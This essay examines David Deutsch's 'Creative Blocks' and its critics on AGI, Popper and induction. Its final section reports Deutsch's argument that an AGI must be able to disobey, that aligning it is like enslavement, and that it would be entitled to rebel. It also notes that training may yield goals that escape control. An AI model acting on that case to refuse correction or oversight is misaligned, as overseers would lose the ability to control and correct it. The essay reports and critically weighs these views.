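# David Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": the argument that AGI needs philosophy, not computing power

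## The ideas behind the essay: universal computers, Popper and induction

David Deutsch is an Oxford physicist who "laid the foundations of the quantum theory of computation", according to a Royal Society citation read out before his *2016 Dennis Sciama Lecture*. In October 2012 he published "Creative Blocks" in the online magazine *Aeon*. The essay argues that the laws of physics allow artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but that the field had made no progress towards it because it lacked a correct theory of how minds create knowledge. People still argue over the essay because AI has since gained many abilities through training ever larger programs on ever more data, an approach that Deutsch thought could not lead to AGI.

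Deutsch's argument rests on two older ideas. He thinks AGI must be possible because of the universality of computation, an idea from computer science and physics. His diagnosis of what went wrong comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). In Peach's interview *David Deutsch* for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Deutsch named Popper as his main philosophical influence.

### Universal computers

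In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A program tells it, for every situation it can be in, what to write and whether to shift the tape one square left or right. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate all the others. If its tape holds a description of another machine, it will work through the same steps as that machine. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited memory. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church also conjectured that the universal machine can compute whatever people would naturally regard as computable, and that no machine with better parts will ever compute more.

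Most people took that as a conjecture about mathematics. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned it into one about physics. He replaced what people would "naturally" call computable with whatever a real physical system can compute, and stated the principle that a universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program turns the computer into a black box whose results no experiment could statistically distinguish from the system's own.

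Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. A classical pendulum has a continuum of possible states, but a Turing machine has only countably many finite inputs, so most of the pendulum's states have no exact counterpart on the tape. Deutsch therefore described a quantum version of the universal machine and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a finite number of states that measurement can tell apart). He added that black hole thermodynamics, if physicists have it right, limits every system inside a bounded surface to a finite number of such states.

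In the full essay, which the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes at length, Deutsch calls universality "a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it". He was more careful in his paper, which proves that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote there that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists know more about the state space and dynamics of the universe. He classed it with the conservation of energy, as an empirical principle that a well-tested future theory could contradict.

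*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objects that Deutsch's proof concerns quantum computation, a broader notion than Turing's. It also questions why anyone needs the proof, since if a brain can think, surely a machine can. The first objection does little to weaken Deutsch's argument, because a quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine, and an ordinary computer can reproduce its workings, very slowly, by multiplying large matrices. The essay also requires only emulation "in arbitrarily fine detail", given enough time and memory, rather than perfect simulation (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012). The second objection does make it plausible that *some* machine could think, but that machine might have to be made of living tissue. Universality yields the stronger conclusion that a program on a general-purpose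 computer would be enough.

AGI is then possible in principle, because the brain is a physical object and some program can do what a brain does, including whatever it does when a person invents a theory. In Patel's podcast interview, also titled *David Deutsch*, Deutsch imagines that love, or mathematical insight, needs a special part of the brain. That part communicates with neighbouring parts through electrical signals and chemical concentrations. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace it, and nobody could tell the difference.

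This implies only that a suitable program exists, not that it would finish in a reasonable time. Deutsch himself reminded Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest route through a set of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Universality also doesn't help anyone find the program. There are 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, strings of just 1,000 bits, so trying them all is hopeless, and a program for a mind is presumably much longer. If people could copy a brain atom by atom, they would avoid the search, but they might understand thought no better afterwards. Deutsch made a similar point to Peach about consciousness. Living things are nothing more than physics and chemistry, yet explaining them took a new theory, evolution. He expects consciousness to need a new mode of explanation too, which nobody has invented yet.

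### Is the computer only a metaphor?

The philosopher John Searle, who attacks the computational view of the brain at length in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, suspected that people held this view largely out of habit. He thought that because people do not understand the brain, they compare it to the newest machine. When he was a child, he recalled, everybody assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard. The neuroscientist Charles Sherrington had compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic systems, Leibniz to a mill, and some ancient Greeks, Searle had heard, to a catapult. Searle was making this point by 1984, when *The Spectator* (1984) summarised most of the list. His examples raise the question of why the computer should be a better comparison than the earlier machines.

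Deutsch replies in the essay that the computer is not a metaphor for the brain, because universality follows from the known laws of physics. This seems right as far as it goes, since there are grounds for thinking that a suitably programmed computer could do everything a brain does, which nobody ever had for a catapult.

But Searle has a better objection that the reply does not answer. He grants that a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He denies that running the program would amount to having a mind, since simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. He argues that a man who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand a word.

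How much Searle's objection weakens Deutsch's argument depends on what AGI is supposed to be. If an AGI must have experiences, universality doesn't settle whether a computer could be one, because the 1985 principle covers only what a measurement could detect. (Deutsch does think the problem of subjective experience is intimately connected with AGI.) If an AGI must create explanations, the comparison with weather fails. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated physicist's theory of dark matter would be a real theory that other physicists could read and test. Creating explanations is central to Deutsch's definition of AGI, so most of the dispute over his essay doesn't depend on whether Searle is right.

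### Popper and the problem of induction

Scientific theories make claims about far more than anyone has observed. The traditional account is that scientists arrive at them by induction, supposedly deriving general theories from repeated observations. But no set of statements about what people have observed logically implies anything about what they have not. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. He also saw that a rule such as "the future will resemble the past" doesn't solve the problem, because the only evidence for the rule is that it has worked so far, and using that as evidence assumes the rule.

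In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) also objects that the rule is empty. Any law of nature, true or false, makes the future resemble the past in *some* respect, and the rule does not specify which respects matter. Every one of the thousands of calendars he had seen before 2000 showed a year beginning with "19". He still expected a "20" on 1 January 2000, and no further "19" for 17,000 years, because he knew how calendars work. Extrapolating from the observations alone would have led him to expect another "19".

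A little algebra shows how bad the problem is. Someone sees the numbers 1, 2, 3 and guesses that the *n*th number is *n*. The formula

*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

fits just as well for every value of *c*, because the added term vanishes at all three observed points. The fourth number is then 4 + 6*c*, which can be anything at all. More data will not help, since one can multiply in another factor for each new point. Any finite set of data fits infinitely many formulas.

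One response is to settle for probability. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, give each hypothesis some initial weight and adjust it as evidence arrives. Popper rejected this as well, and in 1983 he and the philosopher David Miller published a theorem against it, which Deutsch has taken up again in recent work, according to Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. Call the hypothesis *h* and the evidence *e*. Popper and Miller took the part of *h* that goes beyond *e* to be the statement "*h* or not *e*", the least that one must add to *e* in order to get *h*. Learning *e* changes the probability of that statement by

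−(1 − P(*h* | *e*))(1 − P(*e*)),

which is never positive. Evidence can raise the probability of the whole hypothesis, then, without ever raising the probability of the part that was supposed to reach past the evidence. The algebra is sound. Critics deny that "*h* or not *e*" captures what people mean by going beyond the evidence, and without that identification the theorem does not hurt the Bayesian much.

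Popper's solution was to drop the requirement that theories be derived from observations. He held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess, and then look for errors in their guesses by argument and experiment. For example, records of Mediterranean winters, however long, don't show that the Earth's axis is tilted, so somebody had to guess that the tilt causes the seasons. This theory implies that the southern hemisphere has its summer during the northern winter, which a traveller can check. If the traveller finds the same seasons everywhere, either the theory or an assumption behind the test is wrong. If the seasons are opposite, the theory has survived the test but may still be false. Nobody has claimed to derive the theory from the data or to show that it is probable, so there is no inference from data to theory to justify.

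Many philosophers think that this dodges the question of why we should rely on a theory tomorrow merely because it has survived until today. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, acknowledges that they regard Popper's claim to have solved the problem of induction as absurd. He answers that no theory has the kind of authority they are looking for, and that science has never needed it. This replaces Hume's question with the question of how to find and correct mistakes. Much of the disagreement between Popperians and Bayesians is still about whether that replacement is legitimate.

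### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch does not think that testing is enough. In the Greek myth of the seasons, Persephone must visit the underworld every year because of a marriage contract enforced by a magic seed, and her mother Demeter, in her sadness, makes the world cold. This theory is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false. But a Greek who heard that Australia has summer during the Greek winter could have replied that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself, towards the south, and kept the rest of the story. The details of the myth are also arbitrary, since Deutsch makes up a version that fits the facts equally well, in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge by cooling the underworld, pushing its hot air up into our world.

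The tilted-axis theory can't be altered so freely. It depends on how sunlight heats a slanted surface and on the fact that a spinning sphere's axis keeps pointing the same way, and people can check both without reference to the seasons. If the two hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons at the same time, no small change would have made the theory fit. The example illustrates Deutsch's refinement of Popper, that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain.

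The refinement also gives him an answer to the problem of infinitely many formulas that fit the data. An ancient astronomer could have amended the tilt theory to say that the seasons follow the tilt in the known world and that seasons everywhere else fall on the same dates. The amended theory fits everything the astronomer has seen and is just as testable as the original. But if a tilted axis does not produce opposite seasons in the south, it cannot produce the seasons in the known world either, so the amended theory lists dates without explaining them. Good explanations are scarce. Deutsch writes that science usually has one or none for a given phenomenon, and is doing very well when it has two. He does not equate good explanations with simple ones, since "Demeter did it" is about as simple as a theory can be and is still a bad explanation.

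Deutsch gives rough criteria for judging how hard an explanation is to vary. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for its subject, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to fit anything. He declines to make these criteria precise, and he thinks "explanation" has no unambiguous definition because people can always invent new kinds, as Darwin did. Scientists may be able to work with this imprecision, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to write an AGI. A larger gap is that Popper's method begins only once somebody has made a conjecture, and Deutsch says it contains nothing about how to make one.

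### AGI, narrow AI and behaviourism

AI programs in 2012 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task. Years earlier, Deutsch had explained to Peach that there is no formula for the best chess move, so the best chess computers search through the possible continuations as far as time allows. This was enough to beat the world champion but was of no use for anything else. In the essay, he complains that people had come to use the name "artificial intelligence" for game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots, until they had to add "general" to refer to the original goal.

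Deutsch does not count a program as an AGI if it lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people. The ability that matters most to him is creativity, meaning the ability to create new explanations. He thinks any program with this ability would be a person, or what he calls a "universal explainer", and would have a person's rights.

Behaviourism is the view that one can understand minds, or build them, purely in terms of inputs, outputs, rewards and punishments. A passage of the essay quoted in the LessWrong post *Creative blocks* applies this view to values, so that experience strengthens the values it rewards until they dominate behaviour, and eliminates those it punishes. Deutsch rejects this model only for people and AGIs. He thinks it suits most computer programs. He thinks it suits apes too, citing Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one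 another without understanding what the behaviours are for.

Deutsch uses a conjuring trick to argue that someone can predict an outcome without being able to explain it. A person who has watched the cups-and-balls trick often enough can predict every time that the cups will be empty. The conjurer can predict this too, so the two would score the same on their predictions. But if somebody proposes using lighted candles instead of balls, only the conjurer, who knows how the trick works, can say whether that is possible.

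## The argument of 2012 and the first objections

"Creative Blocks" wanders a good deal, but its main argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion. The numbering is not Deutsch's own:

1. AGI is possible, because some program can do whatever a brain does.
2. Six decades of research have brought no progress towards it.
3. The cause is false philosophy. Researchers believe that minds derive their ideas from experience, or that rewards and punishments shape them, and both beliefs are wrong.
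4. Creativity differs in kind from everything else that programs do. Programmers can't specify it as they specify other functions, and they can't reach it by improving what their programs already do.
5. Therefore a theory of how minds create explanations must come first.

The *Guardian* printed a shorter version that leaves out most of the examples supporting the claim about creativity. Conscious Entities found that the cuts made Deutsch seem to miss points he understood very well in the full text.

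As evidence that the field had made no progress, Deutsch cites its failed predictions. Turing expected in 1950 that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction, and in 1968 Arthur C. Clarke expected the same by 2001. In the abridged text on the Oxford Martin School site, Deutsch writes that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay disagreed, citing probabilistic graphical models, which record how variables depend on one another and let a program reason from evidence to its likely causes. Deutsch could accept that these models were useful and still deny that they brought AGI any closer. He compares trying to build an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers "to learn to fly if we build them tall enough", a line that the blog post *Aeon Magazine*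 (2014) quotes. But the comparison applies to these models only if creativity differs in kind, so the lack of progress is not independent evidence for that claim.

The failure to build an AGI could also have practical causes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2012 that the real reasons had "nothing to do with Popperian philosophy", in a passage that ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) reproduces. He blamed weak hardware, too little funding and the difficulty of getting many complicated components to work together. His explanation fits sixty years without an AGI about as well as Deutsch's does. Deutsch's argument therefore depends mostly on whether creativity is unlike other things that programs do.

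Deutsch illustrates the difference with chess. A grandmaster who sacrifices a knight can explain what advantage the sacrifice brings and write an exciting book about it. The program that beats the grandmaster can only prove that the sacrifice does not force a checkmate, and it doesn't know what the object of the game is. The example shows that a program can match people at a task without understanding it. It doesn't show that programmers need a theory of understanding to write a program that understands, which Deutsch argues separately.

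### Specifying a new explanation

Suppose a customer wants a program to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can give the programmer a formula (multiply by nine, divide by five and add 32) or a table of inputs and correct outputs. For temperatures from −50 to 50 degrees in steps of a tenth, the table has 1,001 lines. Either way, the customer can specify exactly what the program must do, and anyone can check whether it does.

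Suppose the customer wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that physicists propose to account for the motions of galaxies. A table of acceptable explanations would defeat the purpose, because whoever wrote it would already have created them. The customer also cannot supply an algorithm that creates explanations, since writing that algorithm is the programmer's job. Deutsch concludes that nobody can specify this function in the ordinary way.

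The LessWrong commenter objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies, discard those that conflict with the data and propose experiments to test the rest. This might be very slow, but that would not make it impossible. The underlying point is that a programmer can write a test for good answers without knowing any of them.

Proof checking shows that this is sometimes true. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A checking program confirms that each line meets this condition and that the last line is the theorem. The program's author needn't know a proof of the theorem, or even whether the theorem is true. "Produce a list that ends in this theorem and passes the check" is therefore a complete specification for something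 that nobody has yet created. If a proof exists, a program could eventually find one by trying every string of symbols in order of length, but in practice that is as hopeless as trying every possible program for a mind.

A Popperian can answer that nobody has a checker for explanations. Stars in the outer parts of many galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter would allow. A program could account for this by giving each galaxy whatever invisible mass its stars' speeds require. That would fit the observed speeds but explain nothing, since the same method would have fitted almost any other speeds. Physicists would reject this account, but to build a checker, a programmer would have to specify their objection. Deutsch would say the account is too easy to vary, but he declines to turn that criterion into a precise rule.

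This answer supports less of the argument than Deutsch claimed. The programmer needs some way of telling good explanations from bad, but doesn't need to know the explanations beforehand. Journal referees can often tell them apart, though none of them has a theory of how minds create explanations. A good automatic judge would be hard to write, but the specification argument doesn't show that philosophers must finish their work before anyone can build one.

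Deutsch has a further reason to distrust tests of output. One Percent Rule's *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports his view that observers cannot gauge how much of the knowledge in a program's answers was in its input and how much the program created. A program that recites Einstein's account of gravity has obviously created no knowledge. This worry is weaker when a program solves a problem that had defeated everyone, because the solution was not in the input, although the method and most of the ingredients may have been. Deutsch also points out in the full essay that a brain cut off from its senses and muscles could go on thinking, so an AGI can't be defined only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. That seems right, but engineers often rely on tests that don't fully define what they are testing for.

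### Evolving a mind without understanding it

An evolutionary algorithm might seem to need no theory, because the programmer writes only a rule for scoring programs. The algorithm starts with a population of random programs, scores each one, keeps the best, copies them with small random changes and repeats.

Deutsch considers using the Turing test as that rule. In this test a judge exchanges typed messages with a program and a person and tries to tell which is which. An automatic judge would need the ability that the algorithm is meant to produce, so someone would have to write an AGI first. Human judges have the ability but are too slow. Five-minute conversations with 1,000 programs in each of 10,000 generations would take about 95 years without a break, and real evolution needed far more generations.

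Another LessWrong commenter replied that the judge needn't be perfect. The commenter's example was evolving a program to predict whether other programs will ever stop running. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case, so a perfect judge of the answers is impossible too. But a crude judge can run the programs for a million steps. If one stops, every candidate that predicted it would run for ever was wrong, which gives the algorithm some information to select on. The candidates might also improve by being tested on their ability to fool one another. Games or simulated hunting and social manoeuvring could similarly serve as a crude judge of intelligence. Deutsch's argument rules out only a judge that recognises the finished ability, and evolution can start with a much cruder one.

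Biological evolution is an even harder case for Deutsch, because it produced human minds without any theory and without a judge who could recognise intelligence.

Deutsch accepts that human creativity evolved, but in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) he rejects the usual view that evolution selected thinkers for innovation. His reason, given earlier in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that for most of prehistory people's tools and customs hardly changed within a lifetime, so inventing new ones can't have been what gave creative people more children. He thinks creativity helped them by making them better at acquiring the culture they already had. A child who sees an adult perform a ritual has to guess which movements matter and what they are for, and that takes creativity. If he is right, a programmer who rewards simulated creatures for inventing things may be rewarding the wrong behaviour.

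In *Postdarwinism*, a chapter of *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly writes that artificial evolution will rival natural evolution only if people run it for immense periods of time, which they don't have, or add further creative mechanisms from nature, if any exist.

These are good reasons to expect that evolving an AGI would be difficult, but they don't show that a theory must come first. Deutsch is in a weak position to argue that it must. Popper regarded evolution as trial and the elimination of error, which is also how he thought people gain knowledge. If blind trial and error once made a mind that creates explanations, then understanding how such a mind works is not a precondition for building one, though it may be the quickest way.

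Conscious Entities raises a similar possibility for human engineers, that practice might come first and theory afterwards. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, for example, was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. A Popperian would answer that engine builders already had some explanations to work from. Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which people already understood, and James Watt improved it after working out that it wasted heat by cooling its cylinder at every stroke. But these explanations were only partial, and the builders made a lot of progress before anyone had a general theory.

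### Induction with more than a calendar

Deutsch's attack on induction rests largely on the example of calendar years, which began with "19" until they began with "20". LessWrong readers objected that he had picked a foolish kind of induction. A machine given only the years 1990 to 1999, and no arithmetic, has no basis for predicting a "20". A machine given every year from 1900 can detect that 0 always follows 9 in the last place, and that the digit to the left then goes up by one. Applying the same rule to the other digits gives 2000. A person has far more evidence than calendars, including what other people say about centuries and counting.

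The variety of the data matters here, not the quantity. A reader sympathetic to Deutsch pointed out that looking at the calendar every second instead of every day would not help.

Critics also thought that Deutsch should have discussed Solomonoff induction. This method, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data, which can be represented as a string of bits. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each additional bit halves its weight. When a new bit of data arrives, the method discards every program that did not output it. It then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

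This provably works well if the data follow any computable rule. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. If some program of *k* bits prints the true sequence, it is never eliminated, so the total weight never falls below 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Whenever the method gives the true next bit a probability of a half or less, the total weight falls by at least half. This can happen at most *k* times, however long the sequence. Given this guarantee, the method does not rely on a naive assumption that the future will look like the past.

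A method that favours the shortest program fitting its data might still get the change from 1999 to 2000 wrong the first time. One program that fits all the years from 1900 to 1999 simply counts upwards. Another prints "19" followed by a two-digit counter that returns to 00 after 99. Which is shorter depends on the programming language. Many programmers chose the second design to save memory, which is why companies spent the late 1990s repairing their software. A library full of dates such as 1789 and 1848 would favour the first program, because the second would need an extra rule to produce them. So the critics are right that such a method can predict the change to "20" if its data are varied enough.

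Deutsch could reply that no one can run Solomonoff's method. Working out which programs survive requires knowing whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print the next bit, and no general procedure can determine this. A defender on LessWrong said that people have built time-limited versions that work as expected, but granted that faster ones are needed. That leaves open how a machine could find good hypotheses in a reasonable time, which is much of what Deutsch wanted to know.

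A deeper Popperian reply is that the method never has to come up with a hypothesis, because it starts with every computable one and uses evidence only to rule some out. The proof shows that an ideal reasoner could choose well among all possible guesses, but not how a physicist, or a program of practical size, comes up with the few worth considering.

The program that Solomonoff induction favors is not necessarily an explanation either. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) argues that AGI needs a system that can generate hard-to-vary explanations, and calls replicating that system a key challenge. A very short program for predicting the planets' motions would plausibly have to contain something like the law of gravitation, as a defender of Solomonoff could argue, but somebody would still have to find the law in the code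 and work out what it meant.

One of Deutsch's complaints about Bayesian reasoning does fail here. He objects that it compares a theory such as "nuclear fusion powers the sun" with its bare denial, which explains nothing. A commenter in *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, another LessWrong discussion, answers that the mathematics compares all the hypotheses, and that the denial is only the sum of a theory's rivals. This is literally true in Solomonoff's method, where each rival is a program with its own weight.

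*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) raises the problem of induction as an objection to neural networks, which are good at approximating complicated functions but can do badly on data unlike any they have seen. The LessWrong reply to Deutsch applies here too, since people also struggle when the future really differs from the past. But they sometimes manage, as in 1939, when physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb, although nobody had ever observed such a reaction. Inductivists say that the physicists had generalised from other experiments, and Popperians say that they had guessed at what atomic nuclei are like and worked out the consequences. Both descriptions fit the episode, but neither is detailed enough to program.

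### Creativity as search

The critic who proposed random hypotheses also claimed that creativity "is just search", guided by experience of similar problems. The critic's example was chess, where beginners consider many moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters seem to rely more on memory. In the critic's view, AI needed better search algorithms, and finding them was a job for engineers.

Other readers were unimpressed. One said that this was like calling dark matter "just physics", and another that sculpture could equally be defined as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The definition fits any process that tries possibilities and keeps some of them, including Popper's conjecture and criticism, so it mostly renames what Deutsch wants explained rather than contradicting him. The critic's own argument shows what is still missing. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all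 search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a good searcher has to exploit something about the problems it actually faces. The definition doesn't explain how it learns what to exploit.

Conscious Entities raises the same question about Popper, whose method begins only once somebody has a conjecture. The blog suggests that people simply *recognise* promising conjectures, and that no algorithm could do this. To apply a rule, one must first recognise the things it applies to. If recognition itself followed rules, those rules would require further recognition, and so on for ever. A commenter answered that the regress can stop at something very simple that is hardwired in the brain, and the blog's author agreed that some neural network structure might stop it. Computers stop it in the same way, since a circuit responds to a voltage without applying a rule about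 voltages. Deutsch couldn't accept the original argument in any case, because universality would be false if brains recognise things and no program could.

A different commenter on the blog imagined how engineers might reach general intelligence by accident. They connect many specialised programs to a component that assigns each problem to a program. The component sometimes picks a program that was not designed for the problem, and some of these mistakes solve the problem anyway. The engineers add another component to detect and keep these successes. The commenter asked whether, after enough rounds of this, anyone could distinguish the result from an AGI. Another commenter replied that the way a system gets its results matters too, because a giant table listing the right response to every input would not be intelligent.

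Deutsch's own history of ideas gives this scenario some support. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he describes how people improving a system for some narrow purpose stumbled on a universal one. Scribes added signs for sounds to their picture writing to make particular words easier to write, and this led to alphabets, which can spell every word in a language, including words not yet invented. A series of modest improvements can therefore produce a difference in kind. Deutsch can reply that adding signs for sounds was the right sort of improvement and that making a chess program faster is not. He may be right, but without a theory of creativity he can't tell in advance which improvements are the right sort.

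### A single missing idea

The essay ends more hopefully than it begins. Humans can create explanations and, in Deutsch's view, apes cannot, so the information that makes the difference must lie in the relatively few places where human DNA differs from that of chimpanzees. In the abridged text on the Oxford Martin School site, he concludes that perhaps "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

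Deutsch gives no figure for the difference, but one can estimate it. DNA is a text in four letters, so each letter takes 2 bits, and the 3.1 billion letters of the human genome take about 775 megabytes. In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium compared the human genome with a draft of the chimpanzee's and found about 35 million places where a single letter differs. Suppose that someone stores these as a list of corrections to the chimpanzee genome. The corrections are about 89 letters apart on average, and an efficient code needs about 7.9 bits to record each gap and 1.6 bits to pick one of the three other letters. The list comes to

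35,000,000 × 9.5 bits ≈ 42 megabytes.

The consortium also found about 5 million insertions and deletions, which add perhaps 20 megabytes, for a total of roughly 60. (This is on the low side, since the draft left out many repetitive stretches of DNA.)

Most of those 60 megabytes probably have nothing to do with creativity. About half of the differences arose in the chimpanzee lineage after it separated from ours, and much of the rest has no known effect on the body. If a tenth of the human half matters, 3 megabytes remain, about as much as the plain text of *War and Peace*. That is small for a computer program but rather long for a single idea, although most of it would presumably concern anatomy, such as hips, skin and teeth. Even a short program can be very hard to find, so Deutsch is too quick to infer from the answer's length that it "cannot be all that difficult".

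A LessWrong commenter found a more serious gap. If intelligence needs four components, A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then only D separates humans from chimpanzees. D may be tiny, but it would do nothing alone. Similarly, a software update of a few kilobytes can give an operating system a new ability, but nobody could work out the rest of the operating system from that file. In 2012 engineers had not built a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities, so they may have been missing much more than D. In that case the relevant figure is nearer to the 775 megabytes of the whole genome, and even this leaves out whatever a child gets from the mother's body during pregnancy and from other people afterwards.

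The best Popperian reply is that much of what apes have is either unnecessary for an AGI or comparatively easy to supply. People who cannot see or move still create explanations, so an AGI may not need an ape's eyesight or agility. Deutsch also thinks that ape cognition is behaviouristic, which would mean that ordinary programming could reproduce it. But the reply leaves open which of an ape's abilities creativity depends on. Memory is surely one, and a way of representing objects and their movements may be another.

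The DNA argument also assumes that humans and apes differ in kind. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that people owe their success mostly to being better at passing inventions on. Chimpanzees have invented spears for hunting bush babies, but their new techniques don't seem to last as human ones do. Brain size may be a simpler explanation. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes that let the same kind of tissue grow for longer might account for much of that. A small difference in DNA is then what we would expect if intelligence needed more of the same tissue, not a new idea.

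## How Deutsch and other Popperians applied the argument to machine learning, 2013 to 2026

After "Creative Blocks", machine learning became the main approach in much of AI. Programmers set up a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A computer then adjusted the numbers to improve a score, so the programmers didn't have to write out how to do the task. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program the company DeepMind had trained this way, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Deutsch did not think any of this brought AGI closer. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that AI and AGI are nearly opposite aims.

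### Why an AGI must be able to disobey

Deutsch again uses chess as his example and argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to continuations likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could instead decide in mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program plays well because its designers have removed such possibilities. Deutsch therefore expects that building an AGI will require giving up the basic technique of machine learning, which is to define a testable objective and train a program to meet it.

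Deutsch applied this to chatbots in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training from feedback. In *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant* (Ferriss, 2023), Deutsch said that a better chatbot answers the question in good English and doesn't contradict itself or say anything politically incorrect, so each improvement rules out more of what it might have said. He said one could prove that a perfect AGI can produce any output, or none at all.

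As it stands, this contrast doesn't work. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>,

which is never zero. If the program draws from these probabilities unaltered, there is no text it couldn't produce. The same is true of a program that picks letters at random. People also rule things out as they learn, and Deutsch grants that an AGI would have to reject bad explanations all the time. His better point is that an AGI could criticise the standards by which it rejects them, and then the standards behind those, whereas a chess program never asks whether winning matters. On this version, what separates AI from AGI is whether a system can revise its own goals.

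Training towards a fixed objective might still produce such a system. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. It shaped their minds without making reproduction their goal. Training might likewise produce a program whose goals differ from its training objective, in which case choosing the objective may not be enough to control the program.

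In 2012, Deutsch argued that AGIs would be people and that enslaving all intelligence would be a catastrophic mistake. In the later essay he extends this to how programmers make them, arguing that creating an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life, and that such an AGI would be entitled to rebel. He doesn't think this applies to present AI, because giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but harms nobody.

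The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether intelligence is enough to give a system rights, in a conversation with Deutsch that the podcaster Joseph Walker moderated (Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*). Pinker said a system might solve every kind of problem with "no one home" to suffer. Deutsch replied that the capacity for experience comes with generality, because a human head also contains nothing but computation. Searle's objection that a simulated mind might not be a mind matters much more to the question of rights than to whether a program could create explanations, because the comparison with slavery is much weaker if an AGI feels nothing.

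If AGIs would have experiences, how people create them matters too. Deutsch thinks that evolving AGIs in a simulated world would be the most immoral experiment in history. In their January 2022 interview, Patel suggested stopping the simulation once general intelligence appeared. Deutsch answered that nobody would recognize the right moment. He thinks that our ancestors at first used creativity only to copy culture. If simulated creatures did the same, they might be creative and suffer for generations before they invented anything an observer would notice.

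### Would a free AGI be safe?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Deutsch thinks doing this to an AGI would cripple its mind and bring about the danger it was supposed to prevent. He told Walker that the most plausible way for AGI to end in doom was a slave revolt. He would give AGIs full human rights and raise them as members of an open society. The obvious worry is that a free and creative system could decide to do terrible things.

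Pinker also doubted that an intelligent system would mind obeying. Following David Hume, he regards a system's goals as separate from its intelligence, so a powerful computer could work on whatever problem people gave it and never want freedom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar claim the orthogonality thesis. Deutsch replied that creativity and obedience contradict each other, because nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium could be used to produce plenty of electricity, so a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

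Pinker accepted that such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked why its goals would have to be unlimited too. Deutsch replied that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that to choose well it would need values it could change. This shows that the machine must be able to change its intermediate goals, but it could do so and still want electricity above all.

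To close this gap, Deutsch denies that minds have a goal "above all". He told Ferriss that many chess players would rather have a good game than win, and that any idea in a mind can conflict with any other, even one of a different kind. A theory of gravity can overturn a belief about geometry, and an idea about physics can clash with one about how to live. He thinks a mind with a goal that no other idea could change wouldn't be general. That is a plausible description of people, but we would need a theory of creativity to settle whether every mind that creates explanations has to be like this, and Deutsch says he has no precise account of creativity yet.

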